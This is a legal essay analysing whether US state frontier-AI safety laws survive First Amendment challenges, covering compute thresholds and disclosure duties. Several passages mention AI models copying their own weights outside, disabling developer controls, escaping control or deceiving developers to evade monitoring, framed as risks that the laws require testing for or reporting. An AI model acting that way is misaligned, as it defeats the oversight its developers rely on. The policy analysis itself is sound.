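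The government has fared better when it targeted what a program does when run. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers could learn from the code, but upheld an order to take it down because the order was aimed at the unlocking. In *Rigby v. Jennings* (2022), a federal judge in Delaware refused to block a state ban on distributing files for 3D-printing gun parts, reasoning that the ban concerned the files' function.

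*CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) may be the most useful of these cases for AI, because it involved a program whose output was in words. The program told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and the defendants who sold it advertised it as something to obey without thinking. The Second Circuit held that those instructions were not protected as speech, because the customer was carrying them out mechanically. Much of what an AI agent writes is closer to those instructions than to conversation, since it consists of commands to other software that often no human reads.

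Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply the software cases to frontier models and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights. People write training and inference algorithms, mostly in Python, and engineers discuss and teach them. No one writes weights or can read them, and they only instruct a machine, so Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. They also compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may be expressive even though its lift shafts and foundations are not. They concede that critics would call the skyscraper comparison unfair because a language model's machinery exists to produce language.

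Mark and Scher rely on *Bernstein* a little too heavily. They read the Ninth Circuit as refusing to protect object code, but the panel left that question open. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one. The distinction between algorithms and weights still seems sound, because it matches what the courts cared about in all five cases. A drafter who follows it would put security duties on weights but not on published methods. This has a real drawback, since a rival who reads how to train a dangerous model may not need to steal one.

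### TikTok and the addictive-feeds ruling

Two recent cases show how judges apply these ideas to large technology companies. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred American companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok unless it left Chinese control. About 170 million people in the United States used the app, many of them to publish videos. According to a summary by the law firm Dorsey, the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, found the law content-neutral because it concerned a foreign adversary's control of the company, and used intermediate scrutiny.

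Congress passed the TikTok law to stop China from collecting Americans' data and from secretly shaping what they watched. The second reason comes close to a concern about speech, but the Court didn't need to rely on it because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law for the first reason alone. An AI safety law should be able to pass the same test. If its sponsors care about both stolen model weights and misinformation, the concern about theft has to be enough to justify the security duties. The opinion is narrow, though, and the Court said it had no clear framework for rules that regulate non-expressive activity but fall mainly on speakers, so *Arcara*'s second exception remains as uncertain as before.

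The other case concerns SB 976, a California law that stops platforms from showing minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a September 2025 opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson, the Ninth Circuit refused to block most of the law. It blocked only a rule that hid "like" counts from minors, which it considered content-based. The court wanted evidence about each company's personalised feed before deciding whether that feed was expressive. Google, Meta and TikTok then sued separately and described their systems in detail.

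Judge Edward Davila ruled against all three companies on 5 August 2026 (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Each company first removes videos that break its written content rules, then ranks the rest by predictions of what a user will do, such as "like" a post or watch a video to the end. Davila held that the ranking expresses nothing and is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The companies argued that their engineers had chosen to maximise engagement, but he found no message in that choice because the algorithm, not the company, determines what the user will see.

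A state could use this reasoning to argue that a chatbot's answer comes from prediction and not from the company's judgment, since developers also train models to produce what people will rate highly. The analogy is imperfect because a chatbot composes its answers, while a feed selects from other people's posts. But Davila treated written content rules as clearly expressive, since a ban on hate speech carries a "moral valence", and a developer's policy on what its model should refuse looks much like those rules. A law that rewrote the policy would interfere with the kind of decision that even Davila would protect. He also rejected an argument about users' right to receive information, partly because minors could still search for any video they liked, as PPC Land reports, but a state that made models withhold information couldn't rely on that reason.

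The ruling may not last. Clay Calvert objects in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026) that protection shouldn't depend on whether a choice carries moral weight, and points out that real feeds mix content rules with predictions, so a judge can't neatly separate the two. Davila refused to suspend the law during the companies' appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by early November (Rijo, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, 2026). Until it does, drafters shouldn't base a law on the mirror theory.

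### Is a duty to prevent "harmful" answers a content rule?

Critics of developer duties say that testing rules are indirect censorship, even when the law calls them a safety process. They argue that a state that can't ban an answer can instead order the developer to test for it and "mitigate" it. In their view, the developer can comply only by training the model not to give the answer, and an official can check compliance only by reading the model's output.

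The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Activists wanted to teach two groups on the US terrorist list how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. The government said that its ban on "material support" for such groups regulated conduct and only had to pass the *O'Brien* test. The Court disagreed, because the activists would break the law by communicating, and whether they broke it depended on what they said. It applied a more demanding test but still upheld the ban, given the danger of helping terrorists.

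So the critics are right about many testing duties, but they can still lose in court. A state could also argue, as Salib does, that a model's answer is nobody's speech. The government couldn't argue this in *Humanitarian Law Project*, which involved people who wanted to speak. If Salib is correct, the case for demanding scrutiny is weaker. But a drafter can't count on that, and how well a testing duty survives will depend heavily on what the developer must look for.

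### One clause, rewritten twice

Suppose a bill contains this clause:

> A large frontier developer shall test each model before release for harmful or extremist answers, and shall take reasonable measures to prevent them.

A clause requiring developers to test for "extremist" or "harmful" output would probably fail a First Amendment challenge. What counts as "extremist" depends on viewpoint, and "harmful" could cover advice on abortion pills under one attorney general and criticism of vaccines under the next. A court would apply strict scrutiny, and the state couldn't show narrow tailoring because the clause has no limits. The developer could also argue that the clause is too vague for it to know what to test for.

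One way to repair the clause is to name a physical harm:

> Before releasing a model, a large frontier developer shall test whether access to it would materially increase a person's ability to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what publicly available resources already allow. The developer shall take reasonable measures to remove any such increase.

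The model can now discuss nerve agents, explain their history or defend their use in war, and none of this matters unless it makes an attack easier. The developer could test for that by giving two groups the same planning task, one with the model and one with only an internet connection, and comparing how far they get. This measures what people can do with the model, regardless of the opinions it expresses. The state's interest in preventing deaths suits *O'Brien*'s third part, and the comparison with public resources helps with the fourth. The vagueness claim is also much weaker.

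This version doesn't fully remove the speech problem. The harm still depends on a person understanding and following what the model wrote, so a court could follow *Humanitarian Law Project* and apply a demanding test. The state could at least defend the clause under that test by showing a compelling interest and explaining the reason for each of the clause's limits.

The other repair is to name a capability:

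> Before releasing a model, a large frontier developer shall test whether the model can, without human direction, break into computer systems, copy its own weights to outside computers, or disable the controls that the developer uses to stop it. The developer shall not operate a model that can do any of these things except under controls that prevent them.

The state has no interest here in what anyone reads. A break-in is the same act whatever language the model uses, and the model's commands go to machines, as in *Vartuli*. A court would probably apply *O'Brien* at most, and the state could argue for *Arcara*, which would leave only rational-basis review. The duty is also broader in practice than a ban on outputs, because a developer can comply by isolating the model without changing what it says to users.

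The capability clause is safer in court, but it doesn't cover a person who asks for help with a pathogen and then does the work by hand. A legislature worried about that needs the first rewrite too, and should put it in a separate section so that a challenge to one doesn't extend to the other. Both versions bind only large frontier developers, so however the tests are worded, the state still has to show that it chose those companies because of the danger and not because they produce speech.

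## Using computing power and revenue to decide who is covered

Both rewritten clauses apply only to large frontier developers, and the way a statute defines that group can itself raise a First Amendment problem. Drafters have mostly defined it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. That number doesn't depend on what the model produces or what political views it expresses, so an official can apply the threshold without reading the model's output.

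A compute threshold also gives companies fair notice. A company has to budget for computers before it starts training, so it should know well ahead whether the law will apply. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that developers can measure compute early and outsiders can verify it. Outside verification is still mostly theoretical, however. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing threshold rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Training runs at the threshold are also so expensive that most startups and universities fall below it without needing an exemption.

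President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the first threshold of this kind, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Trump revoked the order, but the states kept its threshold.

### What the three states count

All three states set the threshold for a frontier developer at more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and for a large frontier developer at more than $500 million in annual gross revenue as well. The count includes integer and floating-point operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly used the same counting rule as California. Because the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, a company that grows very quickly can avoid the heavier duties until the following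 January.

The counting rule is less clear when a company fine-tunes a model that someone else trained. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned a model that already exceeded the compute threshold, Curl thinks it might technically become a frontier developer, even though its business is home rentals. Airbnb might not know that it had, since Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it had used.

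The California and New York laws probably would not cover Airbnb. Both define a frontier developer partly as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and Airbnb would have used only the small amount that fine-tuning takes. The engrossed Illinois bill leaves out those words, so it is less clear whether that bill would cover Airbnb. A drafter should state expressly whether companies that fine-tune other developers' models are covered, because excluding them also exempts companies that build powerful products on those models.

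Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, creates a similar gap. The first version of New York's law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. The final version omits distilled models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

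### Working out the number

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much data it trained on can estimate its training compute with a standard formula:

> training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust it.

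Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a third of the 10²⁶ threshold. Training one with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over it. The smaller model would also cross the threshold if its developer later used more than another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning.

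The formula can greatly overestimate the total for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, its real total would be about 6 × 10²⁴, a twentieth of the estimate. A lawyer who put the advertised parameter count into the formula would wrongly conclude that the model exceeded the threshold.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Compute estimates based only on the original training data are usually too low for these models because they leave out the compute used to generate the attempts. The statutes count reinforcement learning but don't say whether that includes generating the attempts. This may matter more as models grow. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement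 learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are much smaller than frontier models, so the trend may not hold at the sizes the laws cover.

Neither the formula nor the statutes count compute used at inference, when the finished model is running. A developer can get better answers by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that with enough inference, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if they are even roughly right, a model far below the threshold could match one above it.

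### Does a threshold single out a few speakers?

A neutral threshold can still be vulnerable to challenge if it covers very few companies. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the ink and newsprint tax that Burger later cited in *Arcara*. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper that a publication used each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed the tax, and the Star and Tribune company paid about two-thirds of the total. Minnesota defended the exemption as fair to small papers, but the Court said the tax looked more like a penalty on a few of the largest. The Court found no sign of a bad motive, but thought that a power to tax a few newspapers was too easy to abuse.

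Frontier developers could make much the same complaint. Akerman's estimate of perhaps a dozen covered companies is close to Minnesota's 11. SB 53's findings, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also cite the aim of not "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which is uncomfortably similar to Minnesota's excuse.

States will rely on two later cases. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the Court let Arkansas charge sales tax on cable television while exempting newspapers and magazines. It said that taxing speakers differently is not a First Amendment problem unless the tax targets particular ideas or threatens to suppress them. That language helps states, but the facts help less, because Arkansas was extending a general sales tax to about 100 cable systems, whereas an AI safety law is a special rule for a small group.

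*Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994) is the better precedent. Congress had required cable operators to carry local broadcast stations, and the operators objected that the rule did not cover rival ways of delivering television. The Court applied only intermediate scrutiny because cable operators, unlike their rivals, controlled the wire into the home and could shut broadcasters out, a difference unrelated to what anyone broadcast. A state can likewise argue that it chose frontier developers because only their models are likely to escape control or give expert help with a weapon. The developers would point out that the *Turner* rules applied to almost every cable system rather than to a select few. But in the 2025 TikTok case, the Court let Congress single out a company by name because China's control over the app and its users' data made it different, so a compute threshold probably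 won't fail just because it covers few developers.

The revenue threshold is harder to defend on this basis, because a company's revenue is weak evidence of how dangerous its models are. A developer with $400 million in revenue and the most capable model in the world would not need a safety framework. California can argue that the threshold spares firms that would struggle with the cost of complying, a common reason for such thresholds in other laws. Its case would be stronger if the legislature explained why the lighter duties are enough for those firms.

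### Exemptions can bring content back in

Exceptions can make a content-neutral threshold content-based. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), Arkansas taxed general-interest magazines but exempted religious, professional, trade and sports journals. A tax official had to read a magazine to determine whether it was taxable, and the Court struck the scheme down. An AI safety law that exempted models "for education" or "for public-interest journalism" would have the same defect.

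xAI recently relied on an exception in Colorado's now-repealed law to argue that the law took sides on discrimination. The exception covered treatment meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", as Akerman explains. xAI has also used the exemptions in AB 2013 to argue against that law.

New York's RAISE Act has a milder problem, which is that it exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic AI research, as well as Empire AI, a state-supported research computing consortium. SB 53 has no such exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Under *Turner*, a law that favors some speakers triggers strict scrutiny if it reflects a preference for what they say. New York's exemption probably doesn't reflect such a preference. But being trained by a university doesn't make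 a model less able to help someone make a nerve agent, so a developer could use the exemption to question how seriously the state takes the danger. Hardly any university can afford a training run large enough to be covered, so New York has accepted that risk for very little benefit. A legislature that wants to protect research could instead exempt any model that runs only on an isolated network, whoever owns it.

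### Does compute still track capability?

The state's argument from *Turner* depends on the threshold matching a real difference, so evidence linking compute to capability matters in court. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that higher training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the performance models could reach rose consistently with compute after post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run). Before post-training, models with more compute sometimes scored worse than smaller ones. Both papers measured performance on benchmarks, not danger, so a state would still need evidence that more capable models are more dangerous.

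The match gets worse for models behind the frontier and as time passes. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years at the slowest rate and about 3 × 10²² at the fastest. The range is so wide that nobody can say with confidence how long the current threshold will be useful.

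The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the threshold stays fixed, the law could come to cover many unremarkable models while missing efficient dangerous ones. Covering more companies would weaken the objection that the law singles out a few, but the poorer fit between coverage and risk would make it harder to justify under intermediate scrutiny.

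### Other ways to draw the line

No other trigger is clearly better on every point that matters in a speech case:

| Trigger | Neutral about speech? | Clear in advance? | Fit with danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly | Good at the frontier, but worsening |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes | Poor |
| AI research spending | Yes | With good accounting rules | Moderate |
| Capability tests | Depends on the test | No | Potentially the best |
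| Agency list | Depends on the criteria | Only once listed | Depends on the agency |

The case for regulating companies instead of models is that models change too fast. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for rules aimed at the large businesses that build the most powerful systems, much as banking and insurance law regulates firms whose products evolve quickly. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that companies generally want to grow, whereas they try to cut compute costs even without a legal reason to. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Newsom's request, warns that a threshold based on company size alone can miss small but influential developers such as DeepSeek and catch big companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI research spending would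 exclude most of those big companies, though accountants would have to decide what counts as AI research, and an efficient developer could still stay below the threshold.

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, but acknowledges that a specialised model could score poorly on them and still be dangerous. A test of whether a model helps with weapons would catch such a model, but coverage would then depend partly on what the model tells people, a problem the compute threshold avoids. Capability tests also can't be run until the model exists, so the law would have to require someone to test the model before anyone knew whether the law covered it.

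An agency list could combine several measures. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but its regulator can also consider benchmark results or the number of business users, and a scientific panel can flag risky models that fall below that threshold. In the United States, that flexibility would create a First Amendment risk. An official with the power to add a single company to the list could use it to punish the company for what its chatbot says about the governor, so the statute would need narrow written criteria.

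The California report concludes that compute, if legislators use it at all, works best as an easy first filter for deciding who deserves a closer look. This approach also suits the First Amendment, because a neutral number would determine which developers have to test their models, and the results would determine only whether those developers have further obligations. California may soon revise the number, since the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists a deadline of 1 January 2027 for recommendations to the legislature.

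## Requiring companies to publish facts about their models

California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers above their thresholds to disclose information. The usual argument for this approach is that it restricts developers the least. A disclosure law doesn't ban a model or stop it from answering a question, and a developer that has to publish an unflattering fact can dispute its importance in the same document. Disclosure also gives customers and journalists more information, which fits the First Amendment's general preference for more speech. Companies have listed ingredients, published accounts and reported accidents for decades, mostly without constitutional trouble. A legislature that doesn't yet know which safety measures work can use disclosure to find out.

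As an account of the law, this argument is less reliable than it was twenty years ago, because courts have become suspicious of laws that make a company give an opinion, predict the future or describe itself in the government's words. Courts still mostly accept laws that require a company to report what it has done. SB 53 requires both records and predictions, so courts could strike down parts of it and uphold the rest.

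### From a lawyer's advertisement to phone radiation

The lenient test for disclosures comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisement. Philip Zauderer, who practiced in Ohio, advertised in a newspaper to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and the Court ruled that it could. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because it informs customers, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding a fact about the offer. Zauderer had chosen to advertise, and the state only required him to complete the advertisement. Most AI disclosure laws apply even to companies that have advertised nothing, which is one reason judges disagree about whether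 the test covers these laws.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* narrowed the *Zauderer* test in 2018. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions and other care. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own. Unlicensed centres also won, even though they had to disclose a fact about themselves, that they had no medical licence. California had shown only a hypothetical problem, and its rule would have required a "Choose Life" billboard to carry a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. The Court said it wasn't questioning health and safety warnings that had long been considered permissible, but that protects established warnings, such as those on cigarettes, more than a state's new warning about a recent technology.

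The next year, in *CTIA v. Berkeley*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule that phone shops warn customers about radiation. The notice told them that carrying a phone in a pocket could expose them to more than federal guidelines allow. The industry's trade association, CTIA, objected that the notice made safe phones sound dangerous. The court acknowledged the disagreement about the danger but, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note, found that the rule didn't make shops "take sides in a heated political controversy". The notice was true whoever was right about the health effects, because it reported what the guidelines allowed. (A trial judge later blocked the rule for conflicting with federal telecoms regulation, which had nothing to do with speech.)

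An AI law could copy this approach by requiring a developer to tell users when a model has crossed a danger threshold in the developer's own safety framework. The statement would be true even if the threshold was badly chosen. The acrylamide and glyphosate warnings, by contrast, implied a conclusion about cancer that many scientists reject.

Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges also informally distinguish disclosures that explain how a product works from disclosures that suggest it is harmful, and are more cautious about the second kind. If so, AI safety laws are at a disadvantage, because their purpose is to reveal dangers.

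### When a report requires opinions

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked the reporting rules in California's social media law AB 587, but indicated that a state could require a platform to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies. The court objected that the reports had to address hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalisation, topics it called "intensely debated and politically fraught". Even a platform that had never sorted posts into these categories would have had to use them to explain its policies.

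In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) (separate from the 2025 ruling of the same name on addictive feeds), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act that businesses write a risk report before offering a new online feature that children were likely to use. Businesses had to identify how the feature might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the reports raised a censorship problem even without a partisan dispute, because a business had to judge which of other people's posts were harmful. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because a developer assessing whether its model could help someone build a weapon isn't judging anyone's posts.

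After winning its challenge to AB 587 in California, X sued over New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, which requires broadly similar reports. X argued that the act threatened it with lawsuits and large fines unless it disclosed "highly sensitive and controversial speech". Judge John Cronan in Manhattan dismissed the suit on 26 August 2026, as Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters.

Different precedents help explain this. A Manhattan judge must follow the Second Circuit, which has applied *Zauderer* to disclosures that weren't meant to correct misleading advertising, including mercury labels on light bulbs and calorie counts on New York City menus. A dismissal is also a stronger result for a state than the denial of a preliminary injunction, because it ends the case in the trial court without requiring the state to prove its facts. The ruling is good news for New York's RAISE Act, which will probably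 face its first challenge in the same circuit. But it is one trial judge's decision, and the Second Circuit could reverse it. A developer that objects to all three frontier AI laws would do better to challenge California's first.

### xAI's challenge to training-data summaries

California's AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state, however small the company and even if the system is free. Before release, the developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 required topics, which include:

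- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how many data points they contain;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether intellectual property rights protect any of it;
- whether the data include personal information;
- when the developer collected the data and first used them;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. It sets no penalty of its own, so California would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

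xAI sued at the end of 2025. It argued that the law compels speech, that it is too vague to follow, and that forcing a company to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation. xAI's briefs claim that even a partial list of sources would show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the law calls only for general descriptions and that xAI hasn't named one specific secret it would have to give up.

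Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. He started from strict scrutiny, the default for a public disclosure duty under Ninth Circuit precedent, but decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because people could use them to compare AI models on the market. xAI claimed that California's real aim was to remove bias from training data, citing a Senate analysis of the bill. Bernal found that the language about bias came from a supporter's testimony and that nothing in the statute requires a developer to discuss bias. xAI's argument would have been much stronger if a legislator had written the same words into the bill's findings.

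He then declined to use the *Zauderer* test because he thought the case was too far from misleading advertising, even though he was inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial. He applied *Central Hudson* instead, but couldn't yet tell whether the law required more than it needed to. He warned, in passages that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reprints, that "consumer curiosity" alone usually isn't a substantial interest, though California might prove a stronger one. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but not a likelihood.

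xAI lost largely because it brought so little evidence. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Bernal complained of its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He also thought the record too thin to decide the vagueness claim in xAI's favour, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes.

This part of his reasoning may be vulnerable on appeal. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that whoever must prove a point at trial must also prove it at the injunction stage. Under *Central Hudson*, the state has to justify its law, so if the record was too thin to show that AB 2013 was well tailored, that should arguably have counted against California.

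The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. That question is hard for the state because almost anything, including a company's energy bills or its engineers' politics, could help a customer compare two products. The court had not ruled by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal ends.

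### The climate ruling

Nine days before that argument, another Ninth Circuit panel issued the most important disclosure decision for AI safety laws so far, although the case is about greenhouse gases. *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* concerned two California statutes from 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions each year, including direct emissions (Scope 1), emissions from the electricity and heating they buy (Scope 2), and, from 2027, emissions from suppliers, customers and others in their value chain (Scope 3). SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on how climate change threatens their finances. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the court estimated SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and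 SB 261 about 2,675.

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued. In August 2025 Judge Otis Wright refused to block either law. FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting* reports that he considered the emissions figures "purely factual and uncontroversial" and thought the climate-risk reporting requirement would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 that November without giving reasons. Its full opinion, by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, came on 9 November 2026 and reached three different results.

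The panel let California continue to require companies to report their own (Scope 1 and 2) emissions. It classed the reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors, and it compared them to product warnings. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the panel's point that no company had to "assign moral significance to its emissions". The panel didn't decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because the law probably passed intermediate scrutiny anyway. It accepted California's evidence that similar mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7–8%.

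**Other people's emissions.** The panel treated Scope 3 reports as noncommercial speech because they describe what third parties do. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably fails it. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that a company would have to collect data from its suppliers or rely on industry averages, and the court thought neither method was accurate enough. California had also submitted no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

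SB 261, California's climate-risk reporting law, probably fails First Amendment review in full. It would require a company to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to decide how climate change should affect its plans. The court said this made companies express value-laden judgements on a contested political subject, within a framework the state had set. It said California could instead encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly.

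Judge Mark Bennett agreed with part of the judgment and dissented from the rest. The panel sent the case back for Wright to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3 reporting. If it can't, the emissions reports the court had just approved could be blocked too. The deadline for asking the full court to rehear the case was around 23 November, and The Dispute Index listed no petition in an update that day. The ruling concerns only whether the laws stay blocked during the suit, so California can still try to prove its case at trial.

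The ruling shows that the evidence a state needs depends heavily on which test the court applies. The Chamber argued that California should have estimated companies' emissions itself. The court rejected that argument for Scope 1 and 2, where it applied intermediate scrutiny, but accepted state estimates as a less restrictive option for Scope 3, where it applied strict scrutiny. Even for the part of the law that survived, the court rejected California's claim that it needed the reports to stop misleading environmental advertising. It found no evidence that companies discussing climate change routinely misled anyone, and it did not consider a company inherently misleading for advertising its green credentials while lobbying against climate laws.

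*Sanchez* should help California defend AB 2013, because one Ninth Circuit panel must normally follow another's published opinion. A training-data summary describes what a developer itself collected and used, much as a Scope 1 report describes what a company itself emitted. xAI can still argue that the summaries don't affect customers' choices the way emissions affect investors' choices.

### Sorting SB 53's duties

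No court has ruled on SB 53 under the First Amendment. The table gives a prediction from the other cases, chiefly *Sanchez*.

| What the developer must provide | Record or forecast? | Closest comparison | State's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Record | Company's own emissions | Very good |
| Incident reports to the state | Mostly record | Company's own emissions | Good |
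| Results of past risk tests, and outsiders' role in them | Mostly record | Company's own emissions | Good |
| Framework: current security and management practices | Record | Existing moderation policies | Good |
| Framework: danger thresholds and adequacy of safeguards | Judgement | Climate-risk reports | Uncertain |
| Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Forecast | Climate-risk reports | Weakest |
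| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Forecast | Reports on risks to children | Uncertain |

Even the records involve some judgement. SB 53 requires a developer to report when a model deceives it to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Honest engineers could disagree about whether the risk had risen materially. But the developer mainly has to describe an event, and the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. Test results also depend on which test the developer picked and how it scored the answers. That shouldn't matter much in court, since emissions figures rely on estimates too.

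California probably needs more than the argument that SB 53 only makes a developer summarise an assessment it has already completed, and that "our staff concluded in March that the risk was low" is a fact about the past. The same statute requires the developer to describe how it assesses that risk and to follow the description, and a company doesn't volunteer an opinion that the law required it to form. The argument is stronger for developers that ran such assessments before any law required them to.

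SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This provision restricts speech instead of compelling it, and it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A state with evidence of actual deception should be able to defend it more easily than a requirement to publish forecasts.

### Are safety frameworks like climate-risk reports?

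The safety framework is the centre of all three state laws, and both sides can make a good argument from *Sanchez*.

California's best argument is that a safety framework mostly describes what the developer's own product can do and what the developer's staff will do about it. That looks more like reporting a company's own emissions than like complying with SB 261, which required a company to predict how outside forces, such as the weather and future legislation, would affect it. A hospital or bank choosing a model might also want to know how well the developer secures it.

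SB 53 also lets developers set their own danger thresholds and describe their own approach to the topics it lists. A company that considers catastrophic risk from AI far-fetched can say so in its framework and explain why. This makes the law much less like AB 587, in which the state chose the contested categories. SB 53's lack of a minimum standard makes it weak as protection, but it is also one of the law's best features in court.

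A developer would reply that nobody can assess catastrophic risk without predicting how other people will use a model. The developer would have to estimate whether terrorists will use it, whether they have laboratory skills, and whether anyone will stop them. Those predictions involve third parties' conduct, as Scope 3 reporting did, and uncertain future events, as SB 261 did. The state also chose the subject and defined "catastrophe" itself, and whether AI could cause one is now both a political and a technical dispute.

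California's case is weakest on the connection between the required disclosures and commercial transactions. People choose chatbots for price and quality, and very few consider the risk that a model could contribute to a pandemic. The likely victims of a catastrophe never bought anything from the company, and a model used only internally has no customers. California could argue that investors care about catastrophic liability, but the *Sanchez* panel wasn't persuaded that investors' interest justified SB 261.

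If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would have a better case in one respect than it had for climate reports, because the state can't estimate a model's dangers from industry averages. The developer controls the model and the test results. But the leading developers already published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so they could argue that voluntary reporting works as an alternative to a mandate. California would have to show that voluntary frameworks left out important facts, or that companies changed them when they became inconvenient.

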